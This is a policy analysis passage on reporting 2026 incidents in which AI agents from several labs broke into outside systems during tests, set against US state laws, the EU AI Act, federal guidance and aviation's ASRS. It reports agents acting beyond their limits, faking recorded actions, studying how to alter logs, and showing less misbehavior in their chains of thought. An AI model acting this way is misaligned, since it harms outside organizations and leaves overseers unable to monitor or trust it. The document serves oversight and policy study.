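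Existing definitions also leave it unclear whether the case counts as an incident. If the three companies suffered no harm, the OECD would class it as a hazard. In that case, the AI Incident Database might also exclude it because Gemini stopped, unless the editors treated the unauthorized access itself as harm.

The Verge also linked Irregular to similar incidents involving Meta and OpenAI. If a shared weakness in test design contributed to them, readers could miss it when the three developers report separately. A catalog entry for the failure mode, perhaps "hacking test connected to live systems", would group the cases and suggest that testing firms, as well as developers, need to make fixes.

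### Anthropic and Trajectory Labs

Anthropic's disclosures include 20 incomplete visa applications on a live government site and a false tip to Philadelphia police. These are less alarming than a break-in, but they would be harder for an outsider to recognize as AI failures, because people abandon online forms every day and police routinely receive false tips. Unless the developer discloses the incident, the recipient may have no reason to suspect or report an AI model.

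In another case, agents from Trajectory Labs probed the website of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI. Trajectory Labs is not a frontier developer, so a duty that applied only to frontier developers might not have covered this case. Matias and Zhang warn about this kind of gap.

### How long disclosure took

The table compares the three cases where models entered outside systems and at least some dates are public. A dash marks an unconfirmed date. Delays for Hugging Face run from the first day of the breach.

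| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Gemini test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | July 11–13 | June 19 | May |
| Detection | By Hugging Face, July 13 at the latest; by OpenAI, July 19 | By OpenAI, August 12 at the latest | — |
| Developer's notice to those affected | July 20 | September 10 | — |
| Publication | July 16 | September 23 | About September 18 |
| First to disclose | Hugging Face | Australia's prime minister | Wall Street Journal |
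| Event to detection by developer | 8 days | Up to 54 days | — |
| Event to notice | 9 days | 83 days | — |
| Event to publication | 5 days | 96 days | About 110 days or more |

Time zones could change the Medicare figures by a day, because Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed that breach at the United Nations General Assembly in New York, as Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reported.

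The developer did not disclose first in any of the three cases. The Hugging Face breach became public quickly because the victim had a good security team, noticed the attack and chose to publish. Services Australia learned of its breach only when OpenAI emailed the agency nearly three months later. If OpenAI hadn't searched its old records, the agency might never have found out.

Searches like this also make disclosure dates a misleading guide to when failures happened. Several cases became public between July and September, but the Gemini event dates from May and the Medicare breach from June, before the Hugging Face attack led OpenAI to look back. According to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026), Google was one of the few leading AI companies that hadn't disclosed a security lapse by mid-September. The public simply hadn't been told about the May test.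 A catalog should record the date of each event separately from the date of disclosure, and ideally also whether the developer has searched its older logs, so that a careful search doesn't count against the developer.

### What the companies have changed

OpenAI made the most extensive changes. It blocked ExploitGym from running, delayed some of its training and, on July 25, stopped all training and use of the research model behind the attack. The shutdown also showed that a fix can be hard to verify. By July 23, staff had reported stopping all work involving that family of models, but on July 29 OpenAI found and shut down another version still in use.

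OpenAI's longer-term plan includes tighter limits on network access, better-isolated test environments and a central process for handling incidents. The company is also putting much more computing power into monitoring models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work. This should help because agents in the Hugging Face attack often wrote openly about what they were doing, but it may help less with newer models. Fortune (2026) reported that in OpenAI's tests of its next model, Astra, the chain of thought could reveal substantially less about misbehavior.

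Albanese said OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the Medicare breach, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). On September 28, OpenAI apologized for both the unauthorized access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It offered to work with Australia on how developers and governments should identify and disclose such cases. Albanese then said the company had been constructive and open since the breach became public. Google, by contrast, has defended its model's conduct.

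In September, OpenAI also said that it was developing a framework for reporting misalignment that appears in training, testing or public use. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune that voluntary disclosure "has its limits" and that US transparency laws would not have covered these events. The word "misalignment" could also limit the framework, because under Google's reading of it, the Gemini break-ins would not have to be reported.

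## Which AI failures must be reported by law?

As of early December 2026, California is the only US state with a law in force on reporting frontier-model failures, and its officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the law's reporting threshold. New York and Illinois have passed laws with the same threshold, which take effect on January 1, 2027. The European Union's AI Act has separate reporting duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants (Article 73), and for the most powerful general-purpose models (Article 55). No US federal law clearly requires a company to report that an agent has broken out of its limits, according to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026).

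In the table, a dash marks an unconfirmed detail.

| Law | In effect | Deadline | Who receives the report | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | 15 days | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
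| Illinois, SB 315 | January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Enforceable since August 2, 2026 | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office | 3 percent of yearly sales |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | — | 2, 10 or 15 days | National authorities | — |

In all three states, the deadline shrinks to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The developer must then tell the police or another suitable authority.

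### What counts in California, New York and Illinois

SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, applies to frontier developers. It defines them as those who train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report any "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, or alters or steals them, and a death or injury results.
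- A "catastrophic risk" materializes and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes a death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, and only if it shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder, extortion or theft.

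New York adopted the same definition by amending its law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and, on March 27, 2026, signed amendments that aligned it with California's law, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's four kinds of incident almost word for word. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* does too. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026). DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard because developers offer the same models across the country.

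The shared definition has some odd results. If a developer lost control of a model and someone broke an arm as a result, the developer would have to report it. If a model carried out a cyberattack on its own and did $900 million of damage without hurting anyone, the developer probably wouldn't, because the damage falls short of a billion dollars. A cyberattack that a criminal closely supervised could do several billion dollars of damage and still not count. Only the deception clause can apply before anyone is harmed, so nearly all near misses fall outside the definition. The definition also excludes the deletion of PocketOS's customer data.

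The states differ more on timing. California gives developers 15 days from the day they discover an incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours from when they know enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. OpenAI said it waited to tell Australia about the Medicare breach because it wanted to finish investigating. Under New York's wording, a developer could not delay for that reason if the law covered the incident. SB 1047, the stricter California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, also had a 72-hour limit, which the law firm ZwillGen lists among the provisions that SB 53 dropped.

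### What the states will learn, and what the public will

On their reporting forms, the states ask developers for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. None of the three laws specifically requires the developer to give the model's version, the cause or the planned repair. The information on these forms is far less than NHTSA gets about a car crash, and it would rarely be enough to write a catalog entry for a failure mode. New York may later ask for more, because its law lets the new office consider extra requirements, including information about what happened after an incident.

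Members of the public can also submit reports. California's portal accepts them confidentially, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. But each state must review only the reports that developers send, and "may" review the rest. A company attacked by an AI agent could therefore file a detailed report with no assurance that anyone would read it.

All three laws exempt developers' incident reports from public-records requests. Officials can share the reports with other parts of government, and each year they must give lawmakers and the governor a summary with anonymized, aggregated information. California's first summary is due in January 2027, New York's in 2028, and Illinois's in 2029. A state that has received only two or three reports may have to leave out nearly everything of interest to keep the companies anonymous. Keeping the reports secret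 can prevent others from exploiting weaknesses described in them, but a hospital can't tell from an anonymized total whether its own AI model has a known fault.

California requires every frontier developer to report, but only "large" ones, with annual revenue above $500 million, face a civil penalty for failing to. For a company just above that threshold, the maximum penalty is $1 million, or about 0.2 percent of its revenue, compared with about $15 million in the EU.

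### The EU's definition of a serious incident

The EU's trigger is a "serious incident", which Sidhu and colleagues quote from the AI Act. It is an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
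- serious harm to property or the environment

Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system has two days to report an infrastructure disruption, 10 to report a death and 15 to report any other serious incident. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", but sets no fixed number of days.

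This definition is much broader than the American one in some ways. It has no 50-person or billion-dollar minimum, so the $900 million cyberattack would almost certainly count. A hiring tool that illegally rejected disabled applicants could also count, whereas the three state laws do not cover discrimination. But the definition is narrower in that it has no equivalent of the deception clause. A developer that caught its model deceiving it before any harm occurred might have to report the deception to New York but not to the EU.

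### Federal definitions without a federal duty

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published in October, lists ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced AI agents. The three US agencies are the national standards institute, the National Security Agency and the agency that runs the KEV catalog. They call the technology "super intelligence", but the advice concerns agents that companies are already building.

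The agencies define a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that breach the explicit or implied limits their operator set. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to act that way. The event counts whether it happens in development, testing or public use, even if it affects no one outside the company. The agencies give examples beyond hacking, such as unauthorized payments, messages to outsiders and movements of physical machinery.

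A control near-miss is an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. An example might be an agent that finds a working route to the internet but gets no further because someone happens to shut down the server. An agent that breaks out of its test environment has caused a full control incident even if it does no damage, although a harmless event like this would usually be called a near miss.

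The definition of a control incident excludes behavior that follows an attacker's instructions. Amazon Q's behavior would therefore not have counted as one even if the wiper commands a hacker slipped into it had worked. The agencies treat an attack on an AI system as an ordinary cybersecurity incident, which makes sense for deciding who should respond. A catalog of AI failures would need to cover both attacks and control incidents, because a customer can lose files either way.

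The ten practices run from preparation to reporting. The last three advise companies to coordinate with the people affected, notify the government and share information publicly. Others seem to correspond to what went wrong at OpenAI in the summer. They advise companies to limit agents' network access and communication with one another, set criteria for judging an incident's severity, and verify containment before letting agents resume work. Verifying containment might have kept OpenAI from restarting its tests in July while another route to the internet was still open.

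This advice is voluntary, although the largest developers have made related promises. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord that commits them to four layers of controls and audits. More federal guidance is coming. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which summarizes a May meeting of more than 400 participants, lists future work on evidence collection, information sharing and the division of responsibility between developers, deployers and users.

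The practices could still become enforceable under state law. Each of the three state laws lets the state accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of its own reporting rules if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent. A developer that opts for the federal standard and then fails to meet it breaks state law. Illinois would accept only a standard that also requires independent audits, and New York would want copies of the reports. A nonbinding federal document could therefore become enforceable in California or New York if its advice on notifying the government were as strict as the state's own rules.

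### Applying the tests to the Hugging Face breach

The table compares each definition with what OpenAI, Hugging Face and METR disclosed. It assumes that the models involved were large enough for the laws to cover them.

| Test | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| States: interference with a frontier model's weights causes death or injury | Agents took code, credentials and data; no reported injuries | Not met |
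| States: a catastrophic risk causes harm | An autonomous cyberattack, but no sign of 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage | Not met |
| States: loss of control causes death or injury | Agents acted outside their limits; no reported injuries | Not met |
| States: a model deceives its developer | Agents faked some of their recorded actions and studied how to alter logs | Arguable |
| EU: death or serious harm to health | No reported injuries | Not met |
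| EU: irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Hugging Face cut off the agents within days | Probably not met |
| EU: breach of fundamental-rights obligations | Agents copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one | Depends on the data |
| EU: serious harm to property | Agents copied private code and stole credentials | Arguable |
| Federal agencies: control incident | Agents broke into another company without instructions to do so | Met, but reporting is voluntary |

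GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that California's officials decided the breach fell below their threshold. That conclusion is hard to dispute under the three clauses that require death, injury or catastrophic damage.

It is less clear whether the deception clause applies. The faked actions that METR found could count as deception, and ExploitGym tested hacking skill, so OpenAI could not easily argue that it had designed the test to make agents falsify their records. But the fakes were small trials and easy to spot, and the clause also requires the deception to demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". The law doesn't specify how to measure that increase. One official could reasonably regard agents that practice falsifying logs as a clear warning of worse to come, while another could see no connection to an event that kills 50 people. The developer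 has to make this judgment first, because the state normally learns of the incident only if the developer reports it.

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office of the breach, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the breach was reportable but that future ones may not be. Fischer and Presta consider it unclear whether OpenAI had to report the breach. They think the Act's definition of a serious incident arguably doesn't cover it, since nobody was hurt and the damage to property wasn't serious. They note that European Commission guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the guidance isn't binding. A company could therefore make a respectable argument for not reporting a similar breach, and OpenAI's decision to notify is weak evidence of what a less willing developer would do.

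The summer's other cases are weaker candidates for mandatory reporting. Gemini reportedly retrieved no information from the three companies whose systems it entered, and OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had seen patients' records in Australia. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the threshold that the three states share.

Most of these cases would count as control incidents under the federal definition. The definition would also have covered the warnings OpenAI missed, such as the takeover of an internal server that responders discovered on July 5, because a control incident need not affect outsiders. The definition does not depend on what the model wanted, so Google's explanation of "mistaken identity" would not settle whether its case counts. Google could still argue that Gemini's actions were instructed if whoever set up the test had mistakenly included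 real companies among the targets.

### Where the EU inquiry stands

The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. It sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose Claude model had entered the systems of three outside organizations during testing, had voluntarily handed over documents. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

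Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, described the requests in October without naming the companies. The Commission asked about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models, and whether developers run their models in environments that the models can't break out of, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). It also asked whether the breaches had affected any organizations based in the EU.

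The Commission has not opened formal proceedings, although news reports have called this an investigation. A spokesperson told Bloomberg in early December that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings against both companies as early as December, though the decision could slip to January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

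The main legal obstacle is that the AI Act exempts research, and both companies' models broke out during tests. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but several lawyers doubt that the Act applies that broadly. If they are right, the exemption would presumably also weaken any AI company's duty to report failures in tests, where the Hugging Face and Gemini break-ins both began. The American laws are clearer on this point, since their reporting forms include a question about internal use.

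### Reasons to keep the threshold high

A high threshold limits how many reports officials have to read. If every unauthorized action by an AI agent were reportable, a small state office could miss a serious incident. Incidents would also be hard to count. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, and a badly written rule could leave it unclear whether that required one report or 700.

Developers also need to know what the law expects before a state fines them. When Hochul signed the original RAISE Act, she complained that it would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Judging whether an agent's action was "significant", the word the federal agencies use, is usually harder than establishing whether someone has died, and the agencies leave the scoring of severity for future work. That vagueness is a much bigger problem in a law with million-dollar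 penalties than in voluntary guidance.

There is also a case for protecting smaller companies. California's legislature wrote in SB 53 that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies that are behind the frontier. It acknowledged that their models might pose catastrophic risks in the future, and that the state might then need another law.

These are good arguments for a clear rule and a manageable number of reports, but both are possible without waiting for a death. A rule based on unauthorized entry would be easier to apply than the deception clause, and it would have covered every break-in of the summer. New York and Illinois will charge large frontier developers for the cost of running the system, which makes money for staff less of a constraint. An office can also sort reports by urgency, as NHTSA does with serious and minor crashes. The three state laws already require large developers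 to send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Lawmakers could add less urgent near misses to those summaries without creating a new channel.

### What GovAI and Carnegie want changed

The research organization GovAI published its policy brief, by Zaheed Kara, on September 18, 2026. It argues that the existing reporting laws have important gaps, since none of them brought the recent incidents to public attention. Kara makes seven recommendations:

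1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to establish reliably which agent was responsible.
5. Specify which data frontier developers must preserve.
6. Encourage early and candid reports by piloting a safe harbor, a legal promise of reduced liability or penalties for those who report.
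7. Require developers to plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

The first two would have made the most difference in 2026, because together they would have covered the early warnings at OpenAI. Extending the rules to testing matters most in Europe, where the research exemption leaves it unclear whether testing is covered.

Making more events reportable would not solve the problems that attribution and data preservation address. Hugging Face couldn't name the model responsible for its breach, so a duty to report would have helped it little until OpenAI linked the model to the breach. Preserved data may be less useful if agents can change it, so any preservation rule should require a copy that the agents can't reach.

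Independent investigation would be the most expensive of the seven. METR's inquiry was limited in scope and still used about $400,000 worth of AI. A regulator could afford only a few such investigations a year, so Kara's phrase "sufficiently serious" would need its own definition. Neither California nor the EU currently requires these investigations or requires developers to routinely share what they learn.

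*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), the Carnegie Endowment's November 10 report, with Scott Singer as lead writer, is more sympathetic to California's cautious start. It argues that acting too early could entrench ineffective rules, while acting too late could leave people exposed to serious risks. It treats SB 53 mainly as a way to gather evidence for later laws. But it says the state must still ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and it counts how incident reports are sorted among the early choices that will shape the system for years. Some of the report's contributors have since joined organizations with a direct interest in the outcome, including California's Office of Emergency Services, Anthropic and OpenAI.

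Carnegie's reasoning supports a stronger criticism of SB 53 than Carnegie makes in its summary. If the law's purpose is to produce evidence, it has to cover the events policymakers most want to understand. In the law's first year, AI agents from three leading developers broke into outside organizations, and the one such case that California's officials are known to have assessed did not meet the reporting threshold. A threshold that high keeps the office's workload low by excluding most of the incidents it could learn from.

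SB 53 requires a yearly review, with the first due by January 1, 2027, but the review may not address this problem. California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but not the definition of a critical safety incident. New York's office will have a broader role, since its annual report must include any changes to the law that it recommends. The first report isn't due until January 2028.

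## Why would a developer report its own failures?

Developers mostly decided for themselves what to disclose about the 2026 break-ins. Broader laws would still depend on developers, because they hold most of the evidence. A catalog of confirmed failures therefore requires that developers see less risk in reporting a failure than in staying silent.

### What a report costs and what it brings

The biggest risk for a developer that reports its own failures is probably legal. A candid report may set out what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) points out that these details could help prevent the next incident, but could also help a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor prove what the company knew and when. A report can also put off customers, show rivals where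 a product is weak, and take up staff time. For example, OpenAI had to assemble more than a thousand transcripts for METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face breach.

A developer that reports its own failure gets to describe it first. Google gave up that chance by saying nothing about its Gemini test until a newspaper called. A developer may also earn some credit for candor, although Anthropic's experience in October 2026 was mixed. One of its models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and, over time, submitted 20 incomplete applications. Anthropic itself reported this to the government. According to Hoefer, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force then said developers must disclose such incidents immediately and move quickly to remedy any harm.

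In July, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to police in Philadelphia, who later complained that the company took about two months to detect and report it. Anthropic found the tip in late September and notified them in early October, so most of the delay came before the company knew about it. If Anthropic had never looked, it might not have received a complaint.

Developers can also learn from one another's failures. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, though it is unclear how the agreement works in practice. This incentive is limited because a developer learns from its rivals' reports and gains little from its own, so each company would do best if all the others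 reported and it did not.

One remedy is to cut off companies that don't contribute. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the think tank IAPS, suggests a stronger one, a deposit that developers would pay before joining a reporting framework and get back in stages if they took part in good faith. Someone would still have to notice when a developer held something back.

### When concealment pays

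Suppose that disclosing a failure costs a company L, which includes lawsuits, lost business and staff time. If the company conceals the failure and nobody finds out, it pays nothing. If somebody does find out, it pays L anyway, plus a penalty P for hiding it. If the chance of discovery is q, concealment costs q × (L + P) on average. A purely self-interested company therefore reports when:

q > L ÷ (L + P)

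SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation also applies to false or misleading statements, according to McGuireWoods' *California's First-in-the-Nation Frontier AI Law Sets Reporting and Compliance Requirements*. If disclosure would cost the company $20 million, it would report only if it thought the probability of discovery was above 20 ÷ 21, or about 95 percent. The table shows how this threshold changes with other figures, all of them illustrative except the $1 million.

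| Cost of disclosure (L) | Penalty for concealment (P) | Company reports if the chance of discovery exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $1 million | 95% |
| $2 million | $1 million | 67% |
| $20 million | $50 million | 29% |
| $2 million | $50 million | 4% |

Only the ratio between P and L matters, so cutting the loss from disclosure to a tenth has the same effect as multiplying the penalty by ten. If the law doesn't require a report, there is no fine for concealment, so P is zero and the threshold is 100 percent. A company of this kind would then never volunteer anything. Yet Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed incidents that probably fell below the states' reporting threshold, so the model must leave out something important.

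This calculation omits the benefit of reporting. If candor were worth $5 million to the company in the first row, the threshold would fall from 95 to 71 percent. The total penalty can also be much larger than the fine. Cruise paid $2 million in federal penalties for its false crash reports, but California also suspended its permits, partly because Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Frontier developers need no such permit to operate, so regulators have less to threaten them with.

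The model also treats the chance of discovery as fixed, but a company can lower it by keeping fewer logs or never searching old ones. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because it searched. Other people can raise the chance of discovery. GovAI notes that the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, hacked companies and government evaluators, as well as from developers. In the model, a company chooses once between disclosure and silence, but a real company can also delay. The executives who decide may care more about the people harmed, or about their own jobs, than about the company's expected costs.

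### How aviation gets people to report their mistakes

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) is the best-known attempt to make reporting less risky for those who report. It grew out of a near miss in 1974. Hooey (2021), in *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, recounts that a United Airlines crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early on the way into Dulles airport in Virginia and narrowly missed a mountain. The pilots told their company, but no system existed for warning other airlines. Six weeks later, on December 1, the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake and hit the same mountain. All 92 people on board died.

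The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting program in 1975 and promised not to use reports against the people who sent them. People in aviation still had misgivings about reporting to the agency that could punish them, according to *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* by Reynard, a director of the program. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which had no power over pilots' licenses, to run it. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began taking reports in April 1976.

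Anyone can report, including pilots, controllers, flight attendants and mechanics. Two analysts read each report within five working days, and they may phone the reporter with questions. The reporter's name and contact details are on a strip at the top of the form. NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it as proof of filing, without keeping a copy. Analysts also delete the names of other people and companies, and NASA destroys the original report. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) states that NASA has never breached this confidentiality.

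Reporters get two kinds of legal protection. Under what Reynard calls use immunity, the FAA may not use a report, or information derived from it, to punish anyone. Transactional immunity spares the reporter a penalty even if the FAA learns of the violation in some other way. The FAA can still find that a violation occurred, but it won't impose a fine or suspend a license if all of these conditions hold:

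- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident, and it didn't show that the person was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The person sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

Reports of crimes and accidents get neither protection. NASA forwards them, with names, to the FAA and to either the Justice Department or the accident investigators.

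Reynard believes a reporting system could succeed without the waiver of penalties but calls use immunity essential. The FAA narrowed the waiver in 1979 after a dispute over whether it should exist at all, but people kept reporting. ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) says it now usually receives more than 10,000 a month and has received over 2.3 million in total. The increase suggests that a system can attach strict conditions to its protections and still attract reports, but it doesn't prove that the protections work, because air travel has also grown and airlines now forward many of their employees' reports electronically.

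Processing the reports is also cheap. NASA's *Supporting Statement* gives a cost of about $3 million a year for about 126,000 expected ASRS reports, or roughly $24 each.

A single report can reveal a failure mode. One pilot described wings that oscillated in light turbulence on an aircraft fitted with aftermarket winglets, the upturned tips that reduce drag. Hooey quotes the FAA as responding that it had found about 40 similar incidents and started a formal risk process. The FAA had to do this itself because ASRS has no authority to correct safety problems, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*.

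### Why the reports can't give frequencies

NASA doesn't check whether reports are accurate. According to the FAA's guide to the data, even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder's figures. Some people may report mainly for protection from a penalty, while others have never heard of the system or think an event too minor to mention. The reports therefore cover an unknown share of all events, and that share differs between groups. Business Jet Traveler's *Nothing Mysterious About This Drone Report* says NASA warns users that it is hard to infer from voluntary reports how common a problem is.

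The totals are just as hard to interpret. Reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020 because the pandemic grounded flights, so the drop doesn't measure a change in the risk per flight. AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect 'Healthy Safety Culture'* reported that NASA took the return to more than 100,000 reports in 2023 as a sign of a healthy safety culture, but more danger could have produced the same increase. A voluntary channel for AI near misses would have the same limitation.

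### Why a company is not like a pilot

NASA told the White House budget office that ASRS reports come from individuals, not businesses. About 85 percent arrive through airlines, but the airlines are passing on what their employees wrote.

Confidentiality is harder to offer frontier developers than pilots. NASA can keep a pilot's identity hidden because there are many thousands of pilots, but there are only a few frontier developers. If a report described 700 agents attacking a platform for AI models, readers would recognize OpenAI even with its name deleted. Removing the name would also undermine a catalog that needs to identify the faulty product.

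Immunity is also worth less to an AI company than to a pilot. The FAA can waive a license suspension, which is one of the things a pilot fears most. An AI regulator could waive a $1 million fine but couldn't stop customers from leaving. Pilots also have a strong personal reason to want hazards fixed because they are on the plane, whereas a developer's staff are seldom harmed when an agent deletes a customer's database.

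Aviation has a separate arrangement for companies, the FAA's Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program. *Proliferation of voluntarily-submitted safety information*, from the Dutch aerospace research center NLR, describes it as one of three main programs that give airlines or their employees a regulatory incentive to report. The FAA uses the information from these programs to decide where to concentrate its oversight. ASRS would suit employees of frontier developers, but the disclosure program is a closer model for the developers themselves because the regulator can know which company is reporting and offer leniency in exchange.

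### Safe harbor, confidentiality and legal privilege

GovAI recommends piloting a safe harbor for developers, which could take several forms. IAPS, for example, proposes protecting companies from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting framework.

A safe harbor that excused the failure itself could protect negligence. A developer might ignore repeated warnings, report the resulting break-in and then escape paying the victim, which would be a serious injustice. A narrower safe harbor could protect only the report, so that nobody could use it as evidence against the company. Victims could still sue using other evidence, so the developer's logs would have to remain open to a court order.

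Lawmakers could also attach conditions to the protection, as the FAA does. OpenAI's notice to Australia about the Medicare breach would have missed the FAA's 10-day limit. A rule modeled on the FAA's accident exclusion would deny protection for the Hugging Face breach, which harmed another company, but could have covered the security alert two weeks earlier. That distinction would be sensible, because developers have little reason to volunteer near misses, state laws mostly don't require them to, and victims of actual harm would lose nothing.

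The condition that a violation be inadvertent is harder to apply to a company. OpenAI didn't intend its agents to attack anyone, but its staff decided to let the test continue after the June alert. A safe harbor would have to specify whether the condition applies to the agent's behavior or the company's decisions.

Confidentiality reduces a different risk of reporting. The states' exemption from public-records requests helps keep reports from rivals and journalists, but the underlying facts could still come out in a lawsuit, since a plaintiff can ask a court to make the company produce its own records. Confidentiality also conflicts with a public catalog, although an official could keep the report secret and publish a description of the failure mode, much as NASA publishes reports with the names removed.

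Legal privilege gives developers another reason to be cautious about reporting. US law generally protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers when their purpose is legal advice, though not the facts they discuss. A company can therefore have its lawyers direct an internal investigation and keep much of the analysis private. If it gives that analysis to a regulator, it may lose the privilege and have to give it to plaintiffs too, so its lawyers will want the report to be short. A law could let companies share an analysis with the regulator without waiving the privilege. Regulators would probably get fuller reports without much harm to victims, who could still obtain the facts.

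### Employees who know about a failure

A failure is harder to conceal when many employees know about it. If 20 people know and each independently has a 5 percent chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one will do so is 64 percent. If fear of dismissal cuts each person's chance to 1 percent, the combined chance falls to 18 percent. Protecting employees from dismissal can therefore make a developer more willing to report, even if no employee speaks out.

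SB 53 protects whistleblowers at frontier developers and requires internal reporting processes. The protection covers disclosures to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company who have authority over the employee or the power to investigate. The law doesn't list private evaluators such as METR among these recipients.

Contact with METR was central to a dispute at OpenAI that autumn. The company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, after an internal investigation. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) noted reports on October 2 that some material may have gone to an outside AI-safety organization. On October 9, OpenAI said that the three had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and called this a breach of trust. It gave few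 details, but said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The researchers dispute this, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni, who had been working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced AI possible to monitor, believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. They also wrote that they feared communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

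The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI could have had a legitimate reason to act if the researchers shared secrets that METR didn't need, but it hasn't published enough for outsiders to judge. Other employees have to decide what to do without knowing whether the company was right. Someone who sees three colleagues lose their jobs after contact with outside groups may well stay silent, even if the company's reasons were sound.

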